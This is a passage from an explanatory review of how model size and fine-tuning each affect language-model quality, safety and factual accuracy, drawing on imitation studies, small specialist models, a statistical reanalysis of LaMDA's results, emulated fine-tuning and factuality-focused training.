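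The tuned model copied ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model did so 13% of the time and the tuned one 81%. ChatGPT, asked again, used a list 83% of the time. The share of replies with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98% after tuning. But accuracy did not improve on any test of knowledge, coding or general academic subjects, even with more imitation data. In one example, the tuned model explained a machine learning method in the same neat layout as ChatGPT but got the content completely wrong. Raters without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors. GPT-4, used as a judge, made much the same choices as the crowd workers.

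The researchers then tried narrower training, fine-tuning models only on 6,000 short factual questions and answers. ChatGPT wrote these in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on the real test, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
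| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

The smaller model beat the larger untuned one after training on the narrow data, but both sizes got worse after training on the broad data. Part of that drop may come from the format of the answers, because the test counts only exact matches, so a chatty paragraph can be marked wrong even if it contains the right fact. Some of the gain from the narrow data may likewise come from learning to give short answers.

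Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should focus on building better base models. This is good advice for anyone trying to copy a stronger model's general ability from a modest number of its replies. It applies less clearly to fine-tuning with rewards, which they did not try. Copying ChatGPT's style also had some value, since the models became less toxic as they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does.

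### Small specialists and large general models

When a task has a right answer, we don't have to rely on raters' impressions. The small models' wins on these tasks look more convincing, and the limits of those wins are easier to see.

Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tested models on relation extraction. In this task, a model reads a sentence with two names marked in it and chooses a label for how they are related, such as "employer" or "place of birth", from a fixed set. The score, F1, combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the true relations it finds. A tuned model with half a billion parameters averaged 0.83 across seven datasets, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66.

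The problem with GPT-3 recurs here. The two large models ran on default settings and saw no worked examples, so they could not learn how each dataset's annotators used their labels. RoBERTa, a 2019 model, also beat both after training on the task. Christou and Tsoumakas say that small models aren't inherently better and that they did not test them on other kinds of text.

In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) made a tougher comparison and did test the models elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on about 5,500 examples of Italian medical tasks, such as finding drug names in notes and filling in case report forms. They compared it with Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, giving the larger model four worked examples in each prompt. The scores are out of 100.

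| | Tasks used in training | Six new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted with examples | 36.8 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 63.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted with examples | 54.7 | 61.7 |

Fine-tuning added 27 points to the small model's score on the tasks used in training, putting it 9 points ahead of a model almost 20 times its size. It added only 6 points on the new datasets, leaving the small model 22 points behind the larger one.

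All six new datasets are medical and in Italian, so a change of subject cannot explain the drop. Fine-tuning raised the small model's average from 24.6 to 44.6 on the three datasets that involve finding terms in clinical text, even though the notes were new and one dataset asked for a type of term the model had never trained on. Its average fell from 41.9 to 34.0 on the other three, which consist of medical exam questions. Some of this fall may be because the untuned model had four examples and a program that forced its output into a valid format, while the tuned model had neither.

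The large model also scored higher on exam questions of the kind used in training, 82.8 to 64.0. The tuned small model got 80.8% of these questions right when they came with relevant expert text and 47.2% without it, which suggests that it lacked medical knowledge. A few hundred examples can teach a model which words in a note to mark as drug names and how to write them down, but not most of the facts that an exam might ask about. Small specialized models therefore do best when the answer is in the text they are given and the task closely resembles their training.

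Ferrazzi and colleagues did not fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter model, so their results can't show whether it would have gained as much. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) compared tuned and untuned models at each size. They trained fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data contained 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments, and the first test used new participants in the same experiments.

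Fine-tuning lowered the loss of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 0.731 to 0.528, so the typical probability it gave to a person's actual choice rose from 48% to 59%. The untuned 14-billion-parameter model had a loss of 0.647, and all fourteen tuned models beat it. Fine-tuning lowered the 14-billion model's loss to 0.509, only slightly better than the tuned 0.6-billion model. The larger model therefore improved less, perhaps partly because human choices are somewhat random, which limits how well any model can predict them.

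Only three of the fourteen tuned models beat the untuned 14-billion-parameter model on eighteen new experiments. Extra size also helped nearly as much after tuning as before. In the Qwen3 family, ten times the parameters lowered the loss on new experiments by 0.118 before fine-tuning and by 0.104 after it. On the familiar experiments, fine-tuning cut the benefit of size from 0.062 to 0.014. A developer who knows exactly which task a model will do can therefore save a great deal by tuning a small one, but a model for unpredictable requests still benefits from size.

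Training a model on a specialist field is less targeted than training it on a task, and the results are less reliable. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes 7-billion-parameter models adapted to German medicine. After adaptation, one of them won about 3.5 times as many comparisons against a general 24-billion-parameter model as it had before. Despite this large improvement, it would still lose most comparisons if it had started with fewer than one win in seven. The adapted models also tended to mix languages and give unnecessarily long answers.

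*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning made an 8-billion-parameter model worse at medical jargon than its general-purpose counterpart, and more overconfident. The training left the model's knowledge largely unchanged but gave too much weight to the components that respond to specialist terms.

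## The case that it depends on the measure: Google's LaMDA dialogue models

The third view is that size and targeted training improve different things. Size should help a model get facts right, but next-token prediction does not favour safe replies at any model size. If so, comparing the two only makes sense one measure at a time.

Google's LaMDA project was an early test of this idea. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports scores on the same six measures for dialogue models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters, each before and after fine-tuning. We can therefore calculate the effects of size and fine-tuning, and the interaction between them, for every measure.

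### The six measures

Crowd workers judged the models' replies one at a time. Five of the scores are percentages of all replies, and groundedness is a percentage of the replies that make factual claims.

- Sensibleness: the reply makes sense in context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier.
- Specificity: the reply is also specific to its context, as in the Meena study.
- Interestingness: the reply is also likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or is witty, unexpected or insightful.
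- Safety: the reply breaks none of Google's safety rules. These forbid slurs, instructions for harmful activities, conspiracy theories, and medical or financial advice, among other things.
- Groundedness: of the replies that make claims about the world, the share whose claims a known source supports.
- Informativeness: the share of all replies that make a supported claim about the world.

The first three tests used the 1,477 conversation openings from the Meena project. Five workers judged each reply, and it passed if at least three said yes. A reply that didn't make sense automatically failed on specificity and interestingness too.

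The safety test used 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of three workers said the reply did not break it. The groundedness test used 784 turns from conversations on a range of topics. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) say in a Google blog post, also titled *LaMDA*, that the researchers made both tests especially difficult.

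### Generating, filtering and ranking replies

Crowd workers chatted with LaMDA to produce training data, holding 6,400 conversations for quality, 8,000 for safety and 4,000 for groundedness. Other workers then rated the replies in the quality and safety conversations the same way as in the tests.

The researchers used these ratings to train LaMDA to rate its own replies. The model learned to predict the rating from a conversation, a reply and the name of a quality such as "sensible". This takes little compute at run time, because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply and needs only a few more tokens for each rating.

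When a user writes something, the tuned model generates several candidate replies and discards any whose predicted safety is below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability that raters would say yes. Suppose a vague reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.05, and a more pointed one has 0.85, 0.90 and 0.30. The vague reply scores 3.20 and the pointed one 3.75, so the user gets the pointed one even though it is a little less likely to make sense.

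The base models also generated 16 candidates for each reply, but chose among them by length and by the probability the model assigned to each. Bland replies fit many conversations and are often the most probable, which may partly explain the base models' low specificity scores.

The researchers also used the trained judge to rate 2.5 million turns of conversation from the pre-training data, then fine-tuned the model on the best 800,000. Tuning therefore changed both the replies LaMDA wrote and how it chose among them.

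### Checking claims with a search

The researchers gave the tuned models a search system, a calculator and a translator for checking factual claims. Crowd workers used the same tools to look up LaMDA's claims, then rewrote its replies to match what they found, adding links to web sources. From 40,000 dialogue turns of this work, the models learned to write a search query for a draft reply and revise the draft using the results. The first word of each output determines whether the software sends it to the tools or to the user, so the model can search several times before replying.

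In one conversation, a user asked about the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA drafted a reply that praised them and added that she had inspired the painter Miró. This is implausible, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The model searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" and got a museum page about her late start as an artist. It repeated the query and got the next result, a passage from the same page about her earlier work in Japanese flower arrangement. The final reply left out Miró and mentioned the flower arranging, with a link.

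The search results didn't support the claim about Miró, though they didn't show it was false, and LaMDA had been trained to replace unsupported claims. It didn't always do so. When a user asked when Yuri Gagarin landed on the Moon, LaMDA correctly replied that there was no evidence he had. Later in the same conversation, it generated the claim that he had brought back moon rocks.

### Size and tuning compared

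The scores below are percentages. "Tuned" means the full procedure, including search, except in the last row.

| | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, base | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 29.2 |
| 8 billion, base | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 47.1 | 29.5 |
| 137 billion, base | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
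| 2 billion, tuned | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 | 41.8 |
| 8 billion, tuned | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 64.6 | 50.2 |
| 137 billion, tuned | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |
| 137 billion, tuned for quality and safety only | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 50.5 |

Subtracting these scores gives the effects in the next table, in percentage points. The last column gives the size effect as a share of the total gain from the 2-billion base model to the 137-billion tuned one. The share is a range because it depends on whether scaling or fine-tuning is counted first.

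| | Size effect, base models | Training effect, 2 billion | Training effect, 137 billion | Interaction | Size's share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 3.6 | 5.2 | 12.1 | 6.9 | 23–67% |
| Specificity | 3.3 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 0.9 | 10–13% |
| Interestingness | 5.0 | 12.6 | 9.9 | −2.7 | 15–34% |
| Safety | 3.2 | 9.0 | 7.2 | −1.8 | 13–31% |
| Groundedness | 12.9 | 8.0 | 15.3 | 7.3 | 46–72% |
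| Informativeness | 12.1 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 8.4 | 37–62% |

The contrast between specificity and groundedness is the best evidence that the answer depends on the measure. Nearly all of the gain in specificity came from tuning, while size accounts for about half or more of the gain in groundedness. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise more uncommon knowledge. For sensibleness, tuning helped the large model more than twice as much as the small one, so the range is too wide to attribute most of the gain to either size or tuning.

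Size alone raised groundedness by 12.9 points and the average of the three quality measures by only 4.0. The paper's abstract suggests otherwise, saying that scaling alone can improve quality but shows "less improvements on safety and factual grounding". The introduction describes the results better, saying that the gains from size still left safety and groundedness far below human performance.

The tuned 2-billion model also scored higher than the untuned 137-billion one on five of the six measures, losing only on groundedness, by 53.0 to 57.9. To see which of these differences could be due to chance, we can estimate the standard error of the difference between two scores:

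√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of replies used to calculate them. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. The small model's leads on specificity (25.0 points), interestingness (7.6) and safety (5.8) are far larger than that. Its leads on sensibleness (1.6 points, with a standard error of 1.4) and informativeness (0.5, with a standard error of 2.5) are effectively ties. Its 4.9-point deficit on groundedness is only 1.7 standard errors, so it could also be chance.

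Recent studies of other models have found similar patterns. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that factual correctness rises with size in both base and tuned models, with no systematic gain from tuning. Tuning matters more for firmness. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that a tuned model with 8 billion parameters is firmer in its answers than a base model with 70 billion.

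### The safety gain from size

Thoppilan and colleagues write that safety "does not seem to benefit much from model scaling without fine-tuning". They had expected this because of how pre-training works. In their blog post, Cheng and Thoppilan left out "much", which changes the claim from little benefit to no benefit.

The scores don't support the stronger version. The larger base model gave unsafe replies 12.0% of the time instead of 15.2%, a reduction of about a fifth. This 3.2-point difference has a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 5.7 points.

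This calculation treats all 1,458 turns as independent, but they came from 1,166 conversations, and turns from the same conversation may be alike. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data. As a rough check, counting each conversation only once raises the standard error to 1.4 points, and the size effect is still more than twice that. Both models replied to the same turns, so comparing them turn by turn would probably give a more precise estimate, but the LaMDA paper reports only the averages.

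These figures are less certain than they look, because the comparison uses only one model of each size and another training run might have turned out differently. Most of the gain came between 2 and 8 billion parameters, where safety rose by 2.7 points. Going from 8 to 137 billion added only 0.5 points, which could easily be due to chance, so "does not benefit much" is a fair description of that step.

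The paper also says that scaling together with safety tuning significantly improves safety. This is true, but most of the improvement came from tuning. The large tuned model scored 10.4 points higher than the small base model, and tuning the small model alone raised its score by 9.0 points. The three tuned models, from smallest to largest, scored 93.8%, 93.5% and 95.2%, and the difference between the smallest and largest models is only 1.7 standard errors.

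### Percentage points and log-odds

Safety tuning cut unsafe replies by about 60% in both models, from 15.2% to 6.2% in the small one and from 12.0% to 4.8% in the large one. In percentage points, the large model improved less (7.2 points instead of 9.0) because it had fewer unsafe replies before tuning.

Log-odds are one way to allow for different starting points. If p is the share of replies that pass, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero when p is 50% and rise without limit as p approaches 100%, so a good model always has room to improve. The next table gives the LaMDA effects on this scale.

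| | Size effect, base models | Training effect, 2 billion | Training effect, 137 billion | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| Specificity | 0.13 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| Interestingness | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.61 | −0.31 |
| Safety | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Groundedness | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Informativeness | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The safety interaction disappears when it is measured in odds. Tuning multiplied the odds of a safe reply by 2.7 at both sizes, and the larger size multiplied them by 1.3 with or without tuning. Even in points, the interaction was −1.8, only 1.2 standard errors from zero, so these results don't suggest that safety tuning works worse in larger models.

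Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1978, when Geoff Loftus explained that a change of scale can remove any interaction in which the lines don't cross. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revisits his article. The lines would cross if, for example, tuning helped small models and harmed large ones. They don't cross on any LaMDA measure, so a change of scale could remove each of the six interactions.

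Measuring in log-odds removes only the safety interaction, and it makes the sensibleness interaction more striking. Tuning multiplied the odds of a sensible reply by 1.4 in the small model and by 3.0 in the large one. This interaction is several standard errors from zero on either scale, which makes it the best evidence in the study that larger models gain more from tuning. The interactions for groundedness and informativeness are also positive on both scales, but only about two standard errors from zero.

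Whether to use percentage points or log-odds depends on the question. A company that wants to know how many unsafe replies its users will see should use percentage points. Log-odds are usually better for testing whether the same training has a stronger effect in a larger model, especially when scores are close to 0% or 100%.

A poorly chosen measure can also hide the effect of size entirely. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes six tasks on which LaMDA base models with up to 27 billion parameters did little better than guessing, though their loss on the correct answers fell as they grew. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models pressured to abandon a right answer. Larger base models abandoned it about as often as smaller ones. But in 81% of paired comparisons, the right answer kept a better margin over the wrong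 one in the larger model. Among tuned models, the larger ones also abandoned the right answer less often.

### The larger model trained on more text

LaMDA's size effect reflects the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. The 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter models trained for 501,000 and 521,000 steps, while the 137-billion-parameter model trained for 3 million steps. At about 256,000 tokens per step, that is 128, 133 and 768 billion tokens, so the largest model trained on about six times as much text as either smaller model.

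Other sources differ on how much text the largest model trained on. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 674 billion tokens, about five times its figure for the 2-billion-parameter model. Hoffmann and colleagues list only 168 billion, which would make the difference in text small. But Thoppilan and colleagues report 3.55 × 10²³ operations for pre-training the largest model, which implies about 430 billion tokens at 6 operations per parameter per token. The largest model therefore probably trained on three to six times as much text as the others.

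The scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, applied to the token counts from *Emergent Abilities*, predicts that going from the 8-billion to the 137-billion-parameter model lowers the loss by roughly 0.10 through added parameters and 0.08 through added text. The law came from models trained on different text, but these figures suggest that data contributed a good part of the apparent gain from size.

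The 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter base models make a cleaner comparison because they trained on nearly the same amount of text. Groundedness rose by only 2.1 points between them, which could be chance. It rose the other 10.8 points between the 8-billion and 137-billion models, but the amount of text also grew in that step. This doesn't show that the extra text was responsible, because parameters also increased 17-fold, compared with fourfold in the first step. Comparing LaMDA's base models therefore can't establish that parameters alone improve groundedness.

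Among the tuned models, the same step from 2 to 8 billion parameters raised groundedness by 11.6 points, about four standard errors. The extra parameters clearly helped without extra text. The larger model may have written better search queries or used the results better, but the paper doesn't test this.

### What the tuning effect includes

"Fine-tuning" combines even more changes than "size" does. The tuned models were trained on rated conversations, filtered and ranked their replies at run time, and could look up information. The base models had no search system, so they scored lower on groundedness partly because they had to rely on memory.

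Most of the gain in groundedness in the largest LaMDA model came before search was added. Tuning for quality and safety raised the score from 57.9% to 67.9%, and the search training then raised it to 73.2%. One possible reason for the earlier gain is that raters were instructed to mark a reply as not sensible if it was factually wrong, so a model that learned to predict sensibleness would also learn to avoid some false claims. The paper reports this intermediate stage only for the largest model, so we don't know whether search accounted for more of the gain in the smaller ones.

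Groundedness can also rise even if the number of unsupported claims does not fall. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that contained a factual claim, and subtracting informativeness from that gives the share with an unsupported claim. All figures below are percentages of all replies.

| | With a factual claim | Claim supported | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
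| 2 billion, base | 64.9 | 29.2 | 35.7 |
| 2 billion, tuned | 78.9 | 41.8 | 37.1 |
| 137 billion, base | 71.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| 137 billion, tuned for quality and safety only | 74.4 | 50.5 | 23.9 |
| 137 billion, tuned | 85.1 | 62.3 | 22.8 |

In the small model, tuning raised groundedness by adding claims that a source supported, but it didn't reduce the share of replies with unsupported claims. In the large model, that share fell, mostly before the search training. The search training mainly added supported claims. Part of that increase comes from the scoring rules, because raters had to count any reply with a link as making a factual claim, and the search training taught LaMDA to include links.

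A separate test helps distinguish the effects of tuning from those of prompting. The researchers gave base and tuned models the same opening messages and had them play two roles, Mount Everest answering questions about itself and an assistant recommending music. The base models stayed in character in 85% of replies as Everest and 84% as the music assistant, not far below the tuned models' 91% and 89%. But workers judged only 18% of the base model's Everest replies helpful, compared with 65% of the tuned model's. For music, the figures were 31% and 57%. A short prompt was enough to set the role, as it was for much of GPT-3's behaviour, but it didn't make the answers correct and useful.

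### What the tuning cost

Fine-tuning the largest model, with 137 billion parameters, used 64 chips for 36 hours, or 2,304 chip-hours. Pre-training it used 1,024 chips for 57.7 days, or about 1.42 million chip-hours, so fine-tuning took about 0.16% as much processor time. Pre-training this model also produced about 25 of the project's 26 tonnes of carbon emissions.

Enlarging the model took far more computation than tuning it. Pre-training the 137-billion-parameter model took between 200 and 320 times as many operations as pre-training the 2-billion-parameter one, depending on the estimate used for the larger model. Tuning the 2-billion-parameter model took 48 chip-hours. For a developer who cared mainly about specificity or safety, tuning the small model was a very efficient use of computation.

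Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that a base model might have to be "multiple orders of magnitude larger" than their 137-billion-parameter one to match their best tuned model on sensibleness. From 2 to 137 billion parameters, the base models gained about 2 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, closing the remaining 12.1-point gap would take about six more tenfold increases, or a model about a million times larger. Three models are too few to forecast that far, but the calculation shows how slowly the base models were improving with size.

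These comparisons leave out the time people spent producing the fine-tuning data. Five workers judged each of the roughly 61,000 turns in the quality data, giving about 300,000 sets of judgements. Three workers judged each of the 48,000 safety turns, and for the groundedness data, people researched claims and rewrote replies over 40,000 turns. The researchers call this work expensive, time-consuming and complex. But the labelled data amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data, and the same labels could be used for all three sizes of model.

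### The raters and the single safety score

The researchers also asked crowd workers to write replies for comparison. The tuned models scored higher than the workers on interestingness, but Thoppilan and colleagues warn that this is a weak baseline, because the workers had little training and no financial incentive to write interesting replies. When the same workers had search tools, they remained far ahead of LaMDA on groundedness and informativeness.

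A different weakness of the safety score is that it combines many kinds of failure into one number. In the safety conversations, workers labelled 5,570 of LaMDA's turns as harmful, 2,560 as biased and 1,260 as misinformation, with some turns in more than one group. If the test had a similar mix, the score mostly reflects harmful content. Larger models could have become better at avoiding misinformation but no better at avoiding bias, and the score would not show it. The score also gives a mildly rude reply the same weight as instructions for poisoning someone.

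Three raters are few for judgements on which people often disagree. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 104 people in the United States rate all of the same 350 conversations from LaMDA's safety data. The majority view differed from safety experts' labels in 34% of conversations. In 30%, only the experts judged the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the crowd did. The sample deliberately included equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations, so disagreement would probably be less common in ordinary chats. But LaMDA's scores also came from crowd workers, and experts might well have judged more of its replies unsafe. We don't know whether experts would have found the same gains from size and tuning.

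## Factual accuracy: what a larger model knows and what tuning makes it say

A model may get more facts right because it has stored more of them, or because fine-tuning has changed how it answers. The LaMDA scores can't separate these explanations, partly because the tuned models also had a search tool. Later experiments came closer to isolating stored knowledge, first by combining models of different sizes and then by counting the questions a model declines to answer.

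### Combining a large base model with a small model's tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, found a way to estimate what a large base model would say if it had the tuning of a small one. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, needs no further training. It runs three models together and calculates the probability of each possible next token as

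P(token) = (1/Z) × P(large base) × P(small tuned) / P(small base)

The small tuned model's probability for a token divided by the small base model's is above 1 if tuning made the token more likely and below 1 if tuning made it less likely. Z is the total over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The program repeats this calculation for every token of the reply.

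Suppose a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The right answer is Paris. The probabilities below are invented, and only three continuations are possible.

| Next token | Large base | Small tuned | Small base | Before dividing by Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His year of birth | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 0.03 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.73 |
| New York | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.24 |

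The large base model favours the year, which doesn't answer the question. The small tuned model gives a city but doesn't favour the correct one. Tuning made the year 25 times less likely in the small model and nearly doubled the probability of each city. Applying the same changes to the large base model almost eliminates the year. Paris remains three times as likely as New York, a preference that comes from the large model.

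The formula follows from the type of reinforcement learning used for InstructGPT, which maximises a reward r minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best possible solution gives each reply a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model, x the prompt and y the reply. Dividing the tuned model's probability by the starting model's therefore recovers the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. The same division works for a model tuned by imitation, which we can treat as if it had been maximising some reward. Emulated fine-tuning extracts this implied reward from the small pair of models and applies it to the large base model. Strictly, the formula applies to whole replies. Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible reply, so the researchers approximate by rescaling at each token.

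They tested the method on three families of open models: Llama-1 (7 and 65 billion parameters), Llama-2 (7 and 70 billion) and Falcon (7 and 180 billion). The tuned models were existing chat versions. They took 256 prompts from each of two datasets, one of everyday requests, such as for film recommendations, and one of questions that Reddit users had asked about science, history and daily life. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each reply and scored its helpfulness by estimating how likely a very critical user was to be completely satisfied.

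Combining the large base model with the changes that tuning had made in the small one produced nearly 70% of the gain in factuality between the small tuned model and the large tuned model. The opposite combination, the small base model with the changes that tuning had made in the large one, mostly improved helpfulness.

For most tokens, the combined model's probabilities hardly differed from the small tuned model's, so the large base model affected relatively few of them. In a reply about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the tokens whose probabilities changed most included part of the calorie count. We would expect this if the large model mainly contributed facts.

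The 70% figure is approximate, partly because the largest available tuned model in the Llama-1 family had 33 billion parameters, so the "large tuned" score came from a smaller model than the 65-billion base. The researchers also call their second combination "scaling up fine-tuning", which here means tuning a larger model, not using more examples or training for longer. The gain in helpfulness is therefore partly an effect of size too, since the larger model learned more useful behaviour from its tuning.

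Using GPT-4 as the judge adds more uncertainty. Mitchell and colleagues asked crowd workers to check 100 replies, and the workers agreed with GPT-4 on whether a reply contained any error only 61% of the time. Random labels would have agreed with GPT-4 about 50% of the time, because it found errors in about half of the replies. The researchers then checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them. If that rate holds for all the disagreements, GPT-4 judged at most 91% of the replies correctly (61% plus 77% of the other 39%), and the crowd workers at most 70%. GPT-4 was probably the better judge, but the crowd workers' labels do little to confirm its scores.

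A more basic problem is that GPT-4 counted errors and not correct claims. A model can lower its error count by saying less.

### Knowledge, attempts and errors

A factual test depends on how many of the answers a model knows, how many questions it attempts, and how many of those attempts are wrong. If a is the share of questions attempted and e is the share of attempts that are wrong, then

- correct answers = a × (1 − e)
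- wrong answers = a × e
- questions declined = 1 − a

Suppose two models can each answer 40 of 100 questions without guessing. The first attempts 45 questions and gets 40 right and 5 wrong. The second attempts all 100, guesses another 6 correctly, and gets 46 right and 54 wrong. The second model has the higher accuracy over all 100 questions, although it has no more knowledge and makes over ten times as many errors.

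Counts of attempts and errors measure a model's knowledge only indirectly, because a right answer may be a lucky guess and a model may fail to produce a fact it has stored. How much of its stored knowledge appears in its answers depends partly on the examples used in fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning on well-known and little-known facts

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning a model on obscure facts can make it less accurate when answering questions about such facts, even when every training example is true.

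One experiment used training questions about people's occupations and sports and about the countries where things are located. The answer was always "actor", "soccer" or "USA". The questions were divided into two halves by how well known their subjects were. A question about the occupation of Vanessa Angel, for example, went into the well-known half, and one about Edwin Wallock went into the other. The test questions were of the same types but had different answers, so a model could not do well by repeating the three answers from training.

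The base model got 20.1% of the test questions right with prompting alone. Tuning on the well-known subjects raised this to 44.5%, and tuning on the little-known ones raised it to 37.4%. All three results came from the same pre-trained model, so the differences reflect how well it could use what it had stored. Part of the gain over the base model probably came from learning to give short answers in the required form. That can't explain the 7-point difference between the two tuned versions, because both were trained on the same types of question with the same answers.

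Ghosal and colleagues attribute the difference to two ways a model can answer a question. When asked for someone's occupation, it can recall what it has stored about that person or give a common occupation such as "actor". When the person is obscure, the stored link is weak, and giving the common answer does more to lower the training loss. Training then shifts the model's attention from the name to the word "occupation". This affects every question about occupations, including those about people whose occupations are stored well enough for the model to answer correctly.

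The researchers proved that this can happen in a very simple transformer, the kind of network these language models use. They then found the same pattern in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, which attended less to the names after training on little-known subjects. A version trained on famous subjects did about equally well on the best-known fifth of the test questions, but its advantage grew as the researchers included more obscure ones.

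The same thing happened with multiple-choice history questions. A Llama model scored 61.4% after training on the half it knew best, 55.6% after training on the other half, and 58.8% after training on both. Adding true but unfamiliar examples made it less accurate.

In a small simulation, the difference shrank as pre-training continued and the model saw each fact more often. This suggests that more pre-training both stores more facts and makes them harder for later training to suppress. The real models tested had only 7 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how large the effect is in bigger models.

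### Fine-tuning for accuracy

The chat models in the emulated fine-tuning study had learned to imitate good replies or to produce replies that people preferred, and neither method rewards accuracy directly. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried rewarding accuracy instead in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote several short biographies of each person, and GPT-3.5 split these into individual claims. One version of the method checked the claims against Wikipedia. The other turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times and used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. In each pair of biographies, the one with the higher average score became the preferred one, and the Llama model was trained on these preferences without any human labeling.

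The table shows the average number of claims per biography for Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Meta's chat version, with human preferences | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% |
| Preferences based on confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |
| Preferences based on Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |

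Compared with imitation, training on confidence removed 3.1 wrong claims per biography and 0.9 correct ones. The model mostly learned to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong. Training on Wikipedia checks removed about as many wrong claims and added 4.9 correct ones.

The model had probably already stored most of the facts in its extra correct claims but had not been using them. The researchers trained it on biographies of 296 people and tested it on 59 others, so it had little opportunity to learn about the people in the test. Meta's chat version also made more correct claims than the imitation model, but it made more wrong ones too.

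Human checkers confirmed the improvement in the older Llama-1, whose share of correct claims in biographies rose from 58% to 85%. Targeted training can therefore make a small model far more accurate without adding much knowledge. In the emulated fine-tuning experiments, most of the gain in accuracy came from the larger base model, partly because the tuning was meant for other purposes. Tian and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models, so we can't tell whether a larger model would gain as much.

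### Style settles before knowledge

Training on specialist text can change a model's style and knowledge at different speeds. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tracked both in eight Qwen chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on German medical text with the next-token objective used in pre-training, then merged each with its original version so that it would still follow instructions. They tested each model at 18 points during training.

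GPT-5-mini compared the trained models' answers to medical requests with those of the original models. The resulting preference scores reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens of training, while accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions took 3.5 billion. The researchers fitted curves on which gains slow down exponentially. On a typical curve of that kind, accuracy that reaches 90% of its eventual gain at 3.5 billion tokens would have reached only about two-thirds of it by 1.7 billion. A developer who stopped training when the preference scores levelled off would therefore miss a good part of the gain in knowledge.

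GPT-5-mini also rated separate qualities of the answers. Clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelled off early, while factuality kept rising to the end of training and closely followed the multiple-choice results. The change in how often each model used different tokens, which needed no judge to measure, settled after 1.9 billion tokens of training, almost as early as the preference scores.

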